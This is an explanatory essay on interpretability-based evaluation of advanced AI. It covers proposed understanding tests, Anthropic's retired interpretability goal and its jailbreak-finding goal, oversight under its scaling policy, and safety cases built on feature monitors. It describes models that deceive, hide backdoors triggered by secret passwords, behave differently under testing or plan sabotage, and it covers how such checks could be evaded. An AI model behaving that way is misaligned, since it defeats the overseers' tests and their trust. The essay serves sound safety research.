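In 2023 an AI safety researcher argued that standards for advanced AI should test how well developers understand their models. Behavioural tests for deception have to catch a model that may be trying to fool the testers, which could be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive. The proposed "understanding-based evaluation" would require developers to show that they know what sort of model they have and why their training produced it. The requirements would get stricter as models became more capable.

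No developer could have failed this test because, as the researcher acknowledged, nobody knew how to score understanding. One candidate method was causal scrubbing, which scores an explanation that lists the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour. Testers overwrite the activity of all the other parts with activity from unrelated inputs, and the explanation scores well if the behaviour persists. But an explanation that lists the whole network gets full marks, because there is nothing left to overwrite. A usable test would also have to penalise explanations for including parts that don't matter.

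Another researcher proposed a test with a numerical limit in the same year. A government would give the developer hundreds of text prompts, with new ones for every attempt. Without running the model, the developer would have to predict how likely it was to continue each prompt with particular words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words). The average error would have to stay below a fixed limit. One simple way to score this is to average

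|ln *p* − ln *q*|,

where *p* is the predicted probability of a word and *q* is the model's actual probability. Suppose a prompt begins "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developer predicts 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". If the true figures are 5% and 3%, the errors are 0.22 and 0.69. Their average is 0.46, just within an invented limit of 0.5.

Developers could use help from other AI systems only if they could predict those systems equally well. This would stop them from training a near-copy of the model and reading off its answers. The test would be so strict that its proposer thought developers probably couldn't pass it without serious effort, even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters. The proposer suggested starting with a generous limit and tightening it.

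Critics quickly found ways to cheat. A developer could train the model to give dull, predictable answers unless the prompt contained a secret password, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. It could also push the model towards simple word-pair statistics until its predictions were just good enough. A developer could even pass by correctly predicting that the model would do something harmful, so the predicted outputs would also have to be safe.

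The more basic objection is that success on test prompts might not carry over to dangerous situations. A model might be safe except when it sees something the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. The proposer thought this example unrealistic, but accepted that good predictions couldn't establish safety.

The proposer originally claimed that passing the test was enough for deploying a powerful model. In June 2023 they withdrew that claim but kept the test as one tool among several. In March 2024 they stopped endorsing the post because they no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might pretend to share its developers' aims while keeping different ones. Unlike the first retraction, this one didn't concern a weakness in the test, so it won't persuade anyone who still worries about deceptive models.

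### Most problems by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he wanted something like a brain scan, with a high probability of finding faults such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He thought such checks would probably become a key part of how companies test and deploy the most capable models.

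The goal of finding "most" of a model's problems has a date but no list of problems and no detection rate. Nobody can calculate whether a tool meets it without knowing how many problems the model has. Planting faults in a model solves this because the number is known, but the tool's results must then be compared with what prompting alone can find. The best tool in AuditBench found most of the hidden behaviours, but it worked by prompting alone. A goal for interpretability should therefore name the faults and models to be tested, and require tools that examine a model's internals to find faults that prompting misses.

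Amodei's forecast was more cautious than the goal. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He opposed making companies run such scans at the time, because it wasn't clear what a law should specify. He preferred to require them to disclose how they use interpretability before release.

### How much an inspection could rule out

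The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can easily give the answers its testers want, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. An interpretability researcher who used to accept this argument rejected it in 2025 because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons, in overlapping patterns, and the tools for separating them make errors. It is especially hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, since testers may have missed one. They might need to understand 90% of the model, or 99.99%, to rule one out.

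The researcher took high reliability to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expected that neither inspection nor behavioural tests would reach it for superintelligent AI without a breakthrough. One reply is that somebody who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. The researcher answered that the part people thought they understood might still contain hidden information, and doubted that anyone would understand that much of a model.

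The same researcher still wanted interpretability as an extra layer of defence. It helps only if it catches dangerous models that the behavioural tests miss.

Interpretability tools may find faults in released models that prompting misses. Companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, so prompting may reveal less about a released model than about a research model with a planted fault. Experiments with planted faults could therefore overstate how well prompting would compare with internal tools on a real product.

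### A dated goal and its retirement

Anthropic set a more specific goal in February 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of former goals, preserves the wording. By 1 October 2026, the company would carry out systematic "alignment assessments" of whether its model Claude behaved in line with Claude's Constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants it to behave. The assessments would incorporate interpretability findings, and Anthropic would aim for interpretability to give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also check its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

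The company was moderately confident in the interpretability parts of this work and highly confident in the other parts. It warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time available before the model's release.

Comparing interpretability with behavioural methods was the right idea. But Anthropic didn't define "signal" or specify how much would be meaningful. It also promised only to "aim" for meaningful signal, so it could have found nothing new and still kept its promise.

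On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic labelled the goal "retired" and said it wanted more time to consider which alignment goals are most effective. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, included interpretability evidence. It had also used misaligned models to test its arguments, though less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic didn't say in the update whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural methods had missed.

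On the same day Anthropic reported on a goal with a much clearer test. It pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together:

| | Interpretability | Finding jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods | At least match all the outside participants combined |
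| Stated confidence | Moderate | Moderate |
| Deadline | 1 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reported result | Evidence featured in all recent system cards | Matched or beat the best outside submission in all 24 comparisons, and won 23 |
| Status | Retired | Completed early |

Anthropic judged both results itself. But if its jailbreak method had won only 10 of the 24 comparisons, anyone reading the update would have known that it had fallen short. An interpretability goal could work in the same way (the numbers are invented):

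> Two teams shall each search the same 40 models for planted faults. Each team shall use internal tools on a different half of the models, so that every model is searched once with the tools and once without. The teams shall find at least seven more faults with the tools than without them.

Suppose the tools revealed eight faults that the other searches missed, and the other searches revealed one that the tools missed. If the tools made no difference, a split at least this favourable to them would happen only about 2% of the time. Like the earlier tests, this one would need sound models.

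The current roadmap, Anthropic (2026), has dated public goals for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment. Anthropic still expects to be running systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, and it considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027. The interpretability goal has therefore lapsed only months before Anthropic may need what the goal was meant to deliver.

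Other developers offer less to compare. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had some interpretability efforts, and he urged both to do more. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both include safety cases. The advice from Google DeepMind's interpretability team to judge research by concrete tasks doesn't set a score that a model must reach before release.

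### Could a bad result have stopped a release?

Anthropic first published a detailed alignment assessment in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Under the 2026 goal, it would complete such an assessment before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, a regular account of the dangers its models pose. Interpretability findings could therefore inform release decisions, but the goal didn't name any finding that would delay a release. For models used only inside the company, Anthropic could, and usually would, allow temporary use before the assessment was complete.

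Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and how it affects deployment. If researchers found signs of a harmful plan in a model's activations, these two could hold the model back, but the policy doesn't specify an interpretability result that would require them to.

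In its policy, Anthropic does promise to delay in one situation. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, the company will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Evidence from inside the model could be part of that argument, but the policy doesn't define how strong it would have to be.

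Outsiders have a limited role. A third party checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but doesn't judge the substance. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for a review. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, which could embarrass the company. Executives still decide whether to go ahead, but they need approval from the board and the trust if their case depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous too.

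### Flexible goals

Critics of the policy object that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument and is also the one who judges it. They say the company can change its plan at any time, so outsiders have to rely on trust. Anthropic accepts part of this description, since it writes in the policy that roadmap goals "are not hard commitments" and that it will openly grade its own progress.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, summarises two of the company's reasons for this approach. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful developers might take the lead. The earlier policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could have required very expensive safeguards or a pause.

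Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes this pressure in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think it made unreasonable calls. He also worries that rigid commitments can force a company to spend effort on the wrong safeguards, or lead staff to satisfy the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose. He thinks the best goals are ambitious but achievable, so that the prospect of embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews would give staff a reason to meet them.

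Karnofsky concedes that a company with the flexibility to do the right thing can also do nothing. He hopes outsiders will compare what companies publish and pressure the weaker ones. Some readers feel let down by the change. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

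Karnofsky's reasons count against fixed penalties, especially when nobody knows whether a goal is achievable, but they don't justify leaving success undefined. Anthropic didn't commit to pausing anything if it missed its jailbreak goal, yet the goal had a clear baseline and the company met it early. Anthropic could set a similar target for interpretability without promising to withhold a model that missed it.

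A pass mark that did block releases would bring back the pressure Karnofsky describes, since staff would want their model to pass, and this is a good reason to have someone else run the test. Anthropic has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators with more access than outside testers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such access.

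### What a safety case would have to establish

Anthropic has also tried writing something close to a safety case. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage. The report took six months, needed information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Anthropic knew of no complete case of this kind from another leading developer when it released the report.

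Karnofsky prefers Risk Reports, which describe the level of risk whatever it is, because a company can be more honest when it doesn't have to show it has met a standard. That may be true, but a safety case makes a claim that evidence can refute. A Risk Report could accurately describe a very dangerous model without failing at anything.

In 2024, Roger Grosse at Anthropic wrote a hypothetical safety case in which an interpretability result could lead the company to withdraw a model. Researchers would use a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to find "features of high concern", for example one that represents the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these features activated more than a handful of times while the model was in use, the company would withdraw it and return to a weaker one. Anthropic never adopted this as policy.

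A developer would have to find the right features before relying on the rule. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, points out that this is difficult because the features should almost never activate in ordinary use, and the tools generally learn only from what occurs. Researchers could ask the model to misbehave, but a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic. They could instead record its activations while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour, or study an earlier version that hasn't had safety training. Either way, they would have to show that the features work the same way when the finished model forms a harmful plan of its own.

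Less alarming features are easier to study. Researchers could identify a "deception" feature when a model lies harmlessly while playing a dishonest car salesman, then look for the same feature when it assures a programmer that sabotaged code is safe. They would still have to test whether the feature indicates deception in the second case.

The developer would also need to know how often the rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose the features activate in all of 20 deliberately misaligned models. If those models are a fair sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. False alarms would have to be very rare. If the model has 100 million conversations and a "handful" means five, a rate above one false activation per 20 million conversations would lead the developer to withdraw a sound model.

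One of the sketch's authors replied to Goldowsky-Dill that finding such features is an open problem and may not be possible. A rule that combines features might work better, such as one that triggers when a harmful-intent feature is active and no feature for a fictional character is. This could prevent false alarms when the model writes a crime story, but a model that planned sabotage while playing a character would not trigger it.

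Even a rule with known error rates would be only part of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, object that safety cases for advanced AI tend to rely on the developer testing the finished model and finding nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A clean scan of a finished model is likewise only part of the evidence. A stronger case would also explain which training choices made harmful aims unlikely and how the developer would respond if such an aim appeared after release.

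They also object to turning safety arguments into rigid standards, because a safety case should suit a particular system and change as evidence arrives. A limit on feature activations could fit into such a case if the developer justified it for a specific model and use. The developer would have to recheck the limit after further training, because a feature that once indicated a harmful plan might no longer do so.
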